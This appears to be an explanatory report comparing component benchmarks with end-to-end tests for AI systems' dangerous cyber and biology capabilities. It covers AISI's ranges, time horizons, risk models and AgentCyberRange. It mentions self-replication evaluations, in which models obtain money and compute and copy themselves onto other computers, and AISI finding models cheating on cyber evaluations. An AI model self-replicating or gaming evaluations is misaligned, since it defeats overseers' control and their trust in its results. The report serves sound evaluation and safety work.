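# Testing AI systems whole or in parts: realistic threat tasks and component benchmarks

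## What an assembled AI system is and the two ways to test it

Dangerous-capability testing measures whether an AI system could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. AI companies test their own products this way before release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also run these tests. The results influence who gets access to a model and how heavily its developer guards it.

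Testers can score the parts of an AI system separately on short, easily marked tasks and infer from the scores what the whole system could do. Or they can give the whole system a long, realistic task, such as taking over a simulated company network, and see how far it gets. The two approaches can give quite different impressions of the same system, in large part because of how people build these systems.

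### Models, harnesses, tools and routers

The central part of an AI system is the model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found that existing definitions often blur the line between a model and a system. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement in which a computer combines them). A language model does little by itself. According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), Hugging Face's glossary of the field's shifting vocabulary, it takes in text and produces text, keeps no memory between calls and stops after one answer. It can write a request to search the web, but other software has to run the search.

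That other software is the harness. It gives the model its instructions, runs the commands the model outputs, returns the results and controls when the run ends. Some engineers use "scaffold" only for the instructions and "harness" for the loop that acts on them, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words for the same thing. A tool is any outside program that the model can call through the harness, such as a search engine, a database or a program that executes code.

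Some products also contain a router, which is software that sends each request to one of several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how GPT-5, at its launch in August 2025, used a router to choose between a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for hard ones. The choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. Smaller versions of both models took over once a user had reached the usage limit. OpenAI already planned to merge these abilities into a single model. While the router was in place, though, nobody could have predicted what a particular user would get from the reasoning model's score alone.

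An assembled system is one or more models joined with a harness, tools and sometimes a human operator, which someone uses as one thing. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the similar term "compound AI systems". The European Union's *AI Act* makes a similar distinction, under which a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes one only with additions such as a user interface. The distinction also mattered in a court case that Sun and colleagues describe. The court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese chat application, of producing obscene material. It faulted them and not the underlying model because it found that parts they had added led the model to produce the material.

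A harmless example is a research assistant that answers questions about the weather record. A user asks it whether summers in Lisbon have grown hotter since 1950. The harness passes the question to a planner, a model instructed to break jobs into steps. The planner outputs a search request for temperature records, the harness runs the search tool and pastes the results into the planner's next prompt, and the planner picks a dataset. A second model that is good at programming writes a script to calculate the trend. The harness runs the script and, if it crashes, sends the error message back to the coding model for another try. The planner then writes up the answer, perhaps after the user has reviewed the choice of data.

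### Testing a part and testing the whole

A component test is a short, self-contained task that scores one skill, usually of one model. For the Lisbon assistant, it could be a programming exercise for the coding model. An end-to-end test runs from a starting position to a realistic goal (in safety work, often a harmful one), and the system has to find and link the steps itself. For the Lisbon assistant, the tester would ask the Lisbon question and mark the final answer. The tester judges what has actually happened by the end. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent says it has booked a flight, and the tester checks whether the database contains a reservation.

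In cybersecurity, the usual component test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking puzzle solved by finding a hidden string of text. The end-to-end counterpart is the cyber range, a simulated computer network where an AI system can attempt attacks safely. One range in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that it would take humans 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer version had also completed AISI's other range.

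Testers repeat such tasks because a model's output varies from run to run. A result like 3 out of 10 is too low for a customer who wants a system that works every time, but it may be enough for an attacker who needs only one success. A system with a 30% chance of success per attempt has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, provided that the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures.

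In biology, a typical component test is the troubleshooting question. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses 108 of them. Each describes a common laboratory protocol with a serious error and the result it produced, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. The median score among 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience was 42%.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the whole task in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices safety training but no coaching, then had them spend eight weeks in a real laboratory attempting five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Participants received objectives without protocols, so they had to work out the steps.

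### From a single skill to a whole task

Many tests fall between a puzzle and eight weeks of laboratory work. They form a rough scale with four levels, the lowest of which tests a single skill with, for example, a capture-the-flag task or a troubleshooting question.

The next level up is the multi-step scenario, in which the system must combine several skills but the testers have fixed the starting point or reduced the problem. One track of *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of hacking tests, gives the system a foothold on one machine and requires it to extend that foothold across a network. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a biological equivalent. AISI had models write complete laboratory protocols, scored the protocols for feasibility on a ten-point scale, and tried a selection in a real laboratory to check the scores.

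The next level is the whole task in simulation, such as a full cyber range or a biology design project done entirely on a computer. The top level is the whole task with people or physical work involved, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

Tests get slower and more expensive towards the top. The novices' trial took 39 four-hour sessions and ended in August 2025. Its results came out in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. Automated question sets can be ready in time for a launch. NIST, the US standards agency, says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that they cannot meet every objective but are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

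The levels overlap. AISI has scored single stages of a range in isolation, which turns pieces of an end-to-end test into component tests. Tests low on the scale can also involve more than a bare model, since a model cannot solve most hacking puzzles without a harness to run its commands. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

### What the tests are supposed to warn of

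A score at any level means little until someone has specified the harm. A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and with what resources. A foreign intelligence service and an amateur with a laptop call for different tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists better threat models among the priorities for research on AI-assisted hacking.

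Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, show how to construct a set of component tests. They began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, and drew from them seven typical attack chains. An attack chain is the sequence of stages that an intruder must complete to reach a goal in a network. The standard model has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and action on the objective. Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the stages that required the most time, effort and knowledge from attackers, since AI help would change most there. They concluded that existing tests covered exploitation heavily and stages such as avoiding detection too little. A set of component tests can have such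 gaps even when each test is good.

Uplift is how much better people do with AI than with their other resources alone. In a 2024 taxonomy of biology tests, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, proposed that controlled studies measure uplift against existing tools such as internet search. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find therefore scores well on knowledge but gives hardly any uplift. The Forum also distinguishes knowing what a step requires from being able to carry it out.

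A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that developers were converging on one threshold, which a model crosses when it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled people would need to create a biological threat. The Forum added that information alone may not help such people much, because they would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials.

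A model can meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity either by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help, or by planning and executing a novel attack from start to finish, given only a general goal. Component tests can approximate the flaw-finding fairly closely, but the complete attack is end-to-end by definition. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached this level. The company tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

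### Two ways to be wrong

A system can perform worse or better than its component scores suggest. Suppose a task has 32 steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the whole task in about 19% of attempts. If the harness detects every failed step and has the model retry it once, success per step rises to 99.75% and the system finishes about 92% of the time. The component score is 95% in both cases. This is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and an early mistake may stay hidden until much later. If the search tool in the Lisbon example returned temperatures in Fahrenheit while the coding model assumed Celsius, each part would pass its own test but the answer would be wrong.

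Hong and colleagues found that benchmark scores overstated how much models helped novices in the laboratory. Leading models were already outscoring experts on biology benchmarks, yet only 5.2% of novices with access to them completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it is evidence against assuming that a high-scoring model will make an amateur capable. AISI found a similar gap in tests without human participants, where models could find and retrieve the DNA sequences they needed for a design task but struggled to join them in the correct order.

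A test can also make the opposite error and underrate a model because its harness is too plain. When AISI improved the harness around one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best harness also matched the results of a less refined one with only about 13% of the token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt). These results come from better software around a single model, so they don't show that combining several models adds as much.

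The errors have different costs. If scores promise too much, a developer may withhold a useful product or spend its effort guarding against the wrong thing. If they promise too little, a dangerous system may go out with weak safeguards. Much of the disagreement over testing comes down to which error people expect, and it turns on a handful of questions:

- Do component scores predict end-to-end success well enough to stand in for it, at least for some kinds of task?
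- What happens when a human operator is part of the system? A person can rescue a model that is stuck, or fail to get a good answer out of one that has it.
- How much capability comes from the assembly itself, from the harness, the tools and the division of work among models?
- How realistic are the realistic tests? AISI's ranges had no active defenders when it published its April 2026 results, and a model paid no penalty for setting off alarms, so an end-to-end test can flatter a system too.
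- When the two kinds of test disagree about whether a system has crossed a capability threshold, which one should decide?

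## The case for testing components and adding up their scores

Breaking into a computer network takes several skills. An intruder has to find a weakness, write a program that exploits it, get hold of passwords, move from one machine to the next and finally copy or damage the target. People who favour component tests argue that if testers can measure each skill well and know how the skills combine, they don't need to stage the whole attack every time a company finishes a new model. Testers can already measure the separate skills fairly well, but combining the measurements is much harder, and most of the serious objections to component testing are about how people combine them.

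### AISI's narrow tasks

AISI's narrow tasks are probably the best-documented component tests in cybersecurity. Each one gives a model a self-contained target with a weakness to find and exploit. The tasks require skills such as cryptography, attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without seeing its source code). The suite had 96 tasks in July 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* For comparisons with older models, AISI uses 70 of them, grouped into four levels by the experience a person would need: 18 tasks for someone technical who knows little about security (such as a data analyst), 25 for an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. In that comparison, each model got five attempts at each task,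 with at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

Component tests can cost more than runs through a realistic range when the token budget is large, though people often call them cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) gives an average cost of about $10 per attempt with a budget of 50 million tokens, which is much larger than the usual cap. Five attempts at each of 96 tasks would then cost roughly $4,800, though the total would be a good deal lower under the usual cap. A run through the 32-step corporate range cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so ten runs would cost $850. But the component tests produce 480 results on 96 different problems, while the range produces ten results on one. A faulty or oddly easy puzzle hardly moves an average of 96, but a flaw in the range can matter much more to a tester who has only one.

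The tasks also allow comparisons over years. In late 2023, models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time. By late 2025 the best models averaged 50%, and during that year AISI tested the first model to complete an expert-level task. The tasks can also be used to compare rival models. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the ranges, the gap appeared wider, at almost seven months, but AISI gives that result less weight because it has so few ranges.

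Component tests are also better for diagnosis. AISI points out that when a model stalls partway through a range, the record of its progress doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Separate tests can distinguish the two. In the test set that Rodriguez and colleagues derived from real attacks, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of 50 challenges, but the breakdown is more useful than the total. The model solved 40% of the challenges on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and 30% of those on developing malware, but only 11% of those on gathering information and about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Gemini 2.0 Flash dates from around the start of 2025 and these results are long out of date, but a defender deciding where to spend money would want the same kind of breakdown for a current model.

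### From success rates to a time horizon

A percentage of puzzles solved has no obvious meaning outside the suite, so AISI converts success rates into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. This requires a human time for every task. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Those estimates could be too high or too low.

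AISI then fits a curve to each model's results. Models generally succeed less often at tasks that take people longer, and the usual way to describe this is a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, a reflects the model's overall capability, and b reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the t at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate. For 50%, log t = a/b. For 80%, log t = (a − log 4)/b, which always gives a shorter time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI adds the condition that the tasks must resemble those in its suite.

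Comparing the horizons of the best models at different dates gives a rate of progress. AISI reported in December 2025 that the horizon at a 50% success rate had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In November 2025 it had estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which is nearly threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time for the period since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year.

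The newer estimate seems fairly sturdy. When AISI left out any single model, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups' tasks give similar results. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software engineering results of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024. This agreement is one of the better arguments for component tests. Ranges could not have provided it, because the method needs many tasks of different lengths with human completion times. AISI had only two ranges in May 2026 and did not compute time horizons from them.

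By then, though, the narrow suite was becoming too easy. Its longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same for five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. This is saturation, when scores are so near the maximum that a test no longer separates models. If a model never fails at the longest tasks, the data don't show where its curve should start to fall, so the upper limit on its horizon becomes very uncertain. AISI could tell that both models had beaten the 4.7-month trend, but not whether a faster trend had begun.

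The suite's great strength is its comparison over time, but that comparison depends on a token cap that understates the newest models most. AISI keeps the cap partly because success rates without it are now too high to calculate a horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A cap of 2.5 million tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising it to 50 million lifted the estimated 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly two hours to 14 and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper.

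A defender of component tests can fairly reply that this problem comes from limited token budgets and a shortage of hard tasks, and that testers can fix both by paying for more tokens and writing longer tasks. But a hacking task that takes an expert several days will usually require the model to find and link many steps, so it is hardly a component test.

### When one step is missing

If an attack requires a step that a system cannot do, the system cannot carry out the attack. More generally, a system cannot complete a task more often than it completes the hardest necessary step. This is the most solid reasoning that component tests support, because it doesn't require a theory of how the steps combine.

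Component testing needs a separate score for each step. If a task has 32 necessary steps and a system performs 31 perfectly but always fails the last, its average score is 97% even though its success rate on the whole task is zero.

Developers can use this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024, AISI published a template for the part of a safety case that argues a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues used similar reasoning to judge Gemini 2.0 Flash incapable of carrying out an attack from start to finish, after it solved 4 of their 28 medium challenges and none of the 12 hard ones.

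Self-replication tests are another example. They measure whether a model could copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 such tasks, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. When AISI separated the stages, the models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and keep their access. A model must complete these later stages to replicate itself, so a score above 60% does not mean it is more than halfway to doing so.

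The weak point in this argument is the claim that a model "cannot" do something, because a failed test may only mean that the tester stopped too soon. In AISI's work on larger budgets, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not do those tasks.

The step also has to be necessary, and component tests can make a step look more necessary than it is. Rodriguez and colleagues confined each of their vulnerability challenges to a single service, machine, protocol or application, partly to stop a model from getting in by other means, such as stolen passwords, which would have spoiled the measurement. That is sensible test design, but a real intruder could use a stolen password or buy access from criminals who specialise in breaking into organisations. A model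 that is very bad at breaking in may therefore still be useful to someone who has bought access.

The argument also stops applying as models improve. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run. It would be difficult to name a hacking step that systems like these plainly cannot do. Once a system can do every step some of the time, a tester has to work out how the steps combine.

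### Feeding the scores into a threat model

The weights for the sum come from a threat model. Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost to an attacker of a basket of typical attack chains, and how much each new AI model reduces it, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of ordinary goods.

The method begins with the bottlenecks, the stages that take the most resources, counting the difficulty of repeating them against many targets. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a stage counts as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack. Each of the 50 challenges tests at least one skill that matters at a bottleneck. Outside organisations helped write the challenges from scratch so that no model could have seen the answers in its training data. Finally, testers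 would measure how much a model reduces the resources needed for each bottleneck stage and average the reductions, perhaps giving more weight to common or critical attacks.

This gives a defender a sensible list of priorities, but not the probability that an attack will succeed. A large fall in the cost of one stage may change little if another stage still stops most attackers.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do try to estimate the probability. Their project, led by the research organisation SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state. Each model calculates expected annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.

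To find the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 broad tactics. They include a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack, and then multiply:

P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Each factor is the chance that a step of the attack succeeds given that the earlier steps succeeded. The formula therefore does not assume that the steps are independent, but whoever uses it has to know how much earlier successes affect later steps.

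Murray and colleagues use component scores from two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which they rank by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. An expert imagines an attacker whose AI system can solve tasks up to a given difficulty, and estimates that attacker's chance of success at each step of an attack. Nine cybersecurity experts did this twice for ransomware attacks on small firms, with a discussion in between. This risk model required 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight risk models the project used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted with five expert personas. A simulation then draws repeatedly from the ranges of estimates to produce a spread of possible damage.

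In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage, and a system that could solve everything in both benchmarks increased it further. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. This advice is sound because in the ransomware scenario, the only one that both human and simulated experts estimated, the humans expected a much greater increase in total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten. In the other two scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the danger. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who expected unreliable tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly to how those experts reported their uncertainty.

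So turning a component score into a chance of success requires judgement. No data connect a Cybench result with a ransomware gang's chance of success. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (deceiving people into giving access), although some of the modelled attacks begin that way. In the models, each step also either succeeds or fails outright, and defenders do not respond.

The alternatives have problems too. As Murray and colleagues point out, nobody can run a realistic trial in which top state hackers attack espionage targets with and without AI. A trial can also measure only existing systems, while a threat model allows at least a rough estimate for next year's systems. And if two experts disagree about a threat model's total, they can go through the steps to find where they differ. SaferAI's earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert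 Elicitation* (2025), proposes that each measurable step could eventually have its own test under nearly real conditions, which would leave the experts with much less to guess.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

Even if testers had such a test for every step and all the scores were accurate, the combined result could still be almost anything. If the steps in the 32-step task are independent and have the same success rate, the chance of completing the task is that rate raised to the 32nd power. The table extends the example to other success rates and to a third try, assuming the system detects every failure.

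| Success rate per step | Whole task, one try per step | Up to two tries | Up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 52% | 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | over 99% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |

A second try has such a large effect because the step then fails only if both tries fail. At 90% per try, this happens 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the step succeeds 99% of the time. Improving the model from 90% to 98% without retries raises the success rate for the whole task from 3% to 52%, while keeping it at 90% and allowing two retries per step raises the rate to 97%.

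A system with a component score of 90% may therefore almost never finish the whole task, or almost always finish it. The difference is how well it recovers from failed steps, which a test of a single skill may not measure. To recover, the system first has to notice that a step has failed. If it notices only half of its failures and retries those once, its success rate per step rises to 94.5%, and it completes the whole task 16% of the time, compared with 72% if it notices them all. Extra tries also help very little if the system keeps trying nearly the same thing. Rodriguez and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes got stuck in a loop, trying slight variations on a strategy that had already failed.

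Long chains also magnify errors in the component scores. A tester who sees 95 successes in 100 trials can be reasonably confident only that the true rate is between about 89% and 98%. That is precise enough for a single skill, but over 32 independent steps without retries, the chance of finishing could be anywhere from 2% to 52%. Testers also have to check how a model reached its answers before adding up its scores, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

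The success rate on the whole task also depends on whether failures at different steps happen in the same attempts. Suppose again that a system succeeds at each of the 32 steps in 90% of its attempts. If its failures all fall in the same attempts, perhaps because it misreads the network's layout at the start and then gets every step wrong, it completes the whole task 90% of the time. If the failures are spread out so that every attempt contains at least one, it never completes the task. Each step has the same score in both cases. In real attacks, the steps probably affect each other in several ways. Murray and colleagues note that an attacker who has found one way to move between machines can often use it again, which makes later steps easier than separate tests would suggest. But a clumsy entry can succeed and still leave traces that make it harder to avoid detection later.

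The calculation also has to account for how many routes lead to the goal. Murray and colleagues allow for this within a step. Suppose a step has two possible techniques that would work 60% and 50% of the time, independently of each other. If the attacker needs both, the step succeeds 30% of the time. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it succeeds 80% of the time (60 + 50 − 30). If either is enough but there is time for only one, it succeeds 60% of the time at best. An alternative route can help where retrying cannot, because the system lacks the skill for the obvious approach and would fail at it every time. But the number of routes depends mainly on the target, so tests of the model's skills alone cannot measure it. A neglected company network may offer dozens of routes and a well-defended one hardly any.

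## The case for testing the whole system on a realistic task

Supporters of end-to-end tests argue that they give the most direct evidence available about the harm people fear. A company loses its data only when an intruder reaches it, and an intruder who can exploit a weakness perfectly but never finds the vulnerable machine does no damage. Supporters also argue that component tests leave out much of the hardest work. An end-to-end test spares the tester from having to combine component scores, which requires knowing in advance what the steps are, how they affect each other and how many routes the target offers.

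### What a short task gives away

An AI system given a hacking puzzle can take for granted that the target machine has a weakness. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, call this a "presumption of guilt". In a real network, most machines are no use to an intruder, who has to decide where to look, what to try next and when to give up, with no guarantee that a solution exists. The intruder also has to keep track of what it finds, because a password from the second machine may be useless until the seventh.

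Liu and colleagues tested seven models that were in use in 2025, all long since overtaken. Several could exploit one weakness when the vulnerable machine stood alone, but none succeeded in five attempts when the same machine sat among others. That is only one target, but overall scores fell too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the seven, scored 41% on isolated machines and about 26% on networks with several possible targets.

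Parts that work separately may also fail when combined. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automatically built practice networks from 239 real vulnerabilities, each of which an AI agent had already exploited in isolation. They chained the vulnerabilities in threes and discarded combinations that obviously couldn't work, which left 1,840 networks. An agent given working instructions for every step completed the full attack in 62% of these networks, sometimes after a retry. Some of the failures were the agent's own, but others came from conditions that exist only once the parts are joined, such as a tool missing from the machine the attacker has just taken over. A different model retried 150 of the failures and completed only 12.

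### Why the setting matters

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the best-known statement of the underlying idea in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. In their clearest example, a phishing email might tell the recipient to open an attachment before a deadline, as thousands of honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees. A component test of persuasive writing would therefore measure a skill that marketers and criminals both want, so its score would be little guide to the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about biological weapons, for which they consider information easy to find and the physical work hard.

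Their main conclusion is about defences, most of which they would put outside the model, for example in email scanners. They also conclude that testers should build strong attack systems and find out whether these can complete a whole attack chain, from gathering information about a target to hiding the traces, so that defenders get an early warning. They think asking whether a model can be misused is pointless, because the answer is always yes.

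They doubted that developers would do this willingly. A developer that discovers its model can run an attack may have no way to prevent it, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway. This worry has held up only in part. OpenAI worked with the security company Irregular to test its GPT-5.6 Sol model, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software and phones. But nobody outside a company can tell how many tests it chose not to run.

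Narayanan and Kapoor concede some of the argument's limits. Some output, such as sexual images of children, is harmful in any setting, so testing the model alone is enough to check for it. Cullen O'Keefe replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way don't help. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that testing models is not useless.

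The argument also complicates end-to-end testing, because a simulated network is only one setting. If risk depends on context, a system that fails in that network may still succeed against a real company with worse security. The argument therefore supports testing in context but doesn't show which context to use.

### Fifteen web applications and eight networks

*AgentCyberRange*, which researchers at Fudan University published in June 2026, is one of the most thorough attempts at such a test. Anyone can download it, unlike AISI's ranges. It has two tracks, one for attacking websites and one for spreading through an internal network.

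The web track contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real applications, including shops, blogs and business software. Of these, 56 were public and 18 were real flaws that were not public. The researchers planted the other 36 in places that a visitor can reach only by using the application properly, for instance by logging in and finding the right function.

The network track has eight ranges with 156 machines in total. Only 43 lie on an attack chain, and the other 113 are decoys or supporting machines. Some of the ranges contain antivirus software, traps for intruders or a simulated defender, which most cyber ranges lack. The AI system receives only the addresses of the entry points and has to break into the first machine itself, although the researchers describe this track as starting from a foothold.

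The researchers tested six systems, each a pairing of a model with a harness:

- GPT-5.5 with Codex
- Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code
- Qwen 3.7 Max with Qwen Code
- Kimi 2.6 with Kimi Code
- DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Code
- GLM-5.1 with Claude Code

Each system got the same instructions and attack tools, and three attempts at every task. Each attempt was limited to two hours and to 150 steps for a web application or 500 for a network.

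A program checked the results, so a system got no credit for just reporting success. On the web track, the program tested whether the submitted attack hit the right page and had its intended effect, such as reading a random value the researchers had hidden in a database. On the network track, the system had to leave a marker file on each machine it took over.

GPT-5.5 with Codex did best on both tracks. Averaged over three attempts, it solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. The other systems solved between 3% and 15% of the web tasks and between 6% and 15% of the network tasks. The network score counts machines rather than completed networks, so 31.7% is not the chance that GPT-5.5 would complete an intrusion. In some ranges the best systems took over nearly every machine, and in others they got no further than the entry point.

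OpenAI has since released newer models, so the absolute scores are out of date. The comparison the researchers made by giving the systems hints should remain useful for longer.

### The value of a hint

The researchers ran every task at three levels of information. On the web track, the first hint identified the vulnerable pages, and the second added the type of vulnerability. On the network track, the first hint was a map of the network, and the second identified specific weaknesses, including some places where passwords had leaked. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5 with Codex, both averaged over three attempts and counting a task as solved if any of the three succeeded.

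| Information given | Web, average | Web, any of three | Network, average | Network, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| First hint | 32.1% | 47.3% | 32.5% | 43.9% |
| Both hints | 33.0% | 43.6% | 46.3% | 68.3% |

With both hints, a web task comes close to a component test, because the system knows the page and the kind of flaw and only has to exploit it. The gap between the top and bottom rows is therefore a rough estimate of what component tests leave out. Removing the hints eliminates about half of the successes on the web track (16.9 of 33.0 points) and about a third on the network track (14.6 of 46.3 points).

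Different hints helped on the two tracks. On the web track, knowing where to look doubled the score, while knowing the type of flaw added almost nothing. On the network track, the map added almost nothing, while naming the weaknesses added nearly 14 points. A system can probably draw its own map with ordinary scanning, but it still has to work out which of about 20 machines is worth attacking. The pattern also holds for the average of all six systems.

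The gap may overstate how hard it is to find a step, because a hint can also make the step easier to carry out. For example, the name of a public vulnerability may remind the model how other people exploited it. This is a serious problem for the network results but less of one for the web results, where the first hint gave only a location and still produced nearly all of the gain. I would therefore put most weight on the increase from 16.1% to 32.1%.

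Part of the gap may also close with a higher step limit, because a system that knows where to look has more of its 150 steps left for the attack. Two other features of the design make the gap too small. Even with both hints, a system on the network track still has to link its attacks across machines, which no component test would require. The researchers also ran the two tracks separately, so no system had to exploit one of the 110 web vulnerabilities and then continue into a network.

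Testers also can't correct component scores by a fixed amount, because the gap varies between systems. On the network track, both hints together raised the scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 by about 15 points each, but those of the other four systems by only three to seven points, since knowing where a weakness is doesn't help a system that can't exploit it.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They tested four models on RangeBench, a collection of the 1,148 networks in which their agent had completed the attack. On each network, a model must take over three machines in order. Kimi K3, the best model, completed the whole chain in 15.4% of runs without hints and 20.1% with a map. When it was also given the target services, their vulnerabilities and the necessary passwords, it succeeded in 55.7%. The other three models followed the same pattern. Because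 the hints identify public vulnerabilities, Jiang and colleagues give the same warning about familiarity.

The data also show that withholding hints hurt Kimi K3 more after the first break-in than before it, as supporters of end-to-end tests would expect. With full hints, it took over the first machine in about 74% of runs, and three quarters of those runs went on to finish the chain. Without hints, it took over the first machine in about 46% of runs, and only a third of those finished. Irrelevant machines also made the attack harder. When the number of visible machines rose from about 7 to about 50, Kimi K3's success rate with full hints fell from 60.8% to 50.2%, and it needed 70% more tool calls.

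RangeBench also weakens the practical objection that testers have too few ranges to draw firm conclusions. Setting up and checking a network took 16 minutes on average, without an expert designing each one. The trade-off is less variety, because every network is a straight chain of three known vulnerabilities.

### How the systems failed

On the web track of *AgentCyberRange*, the systems failed mainly because they never reached the vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away.

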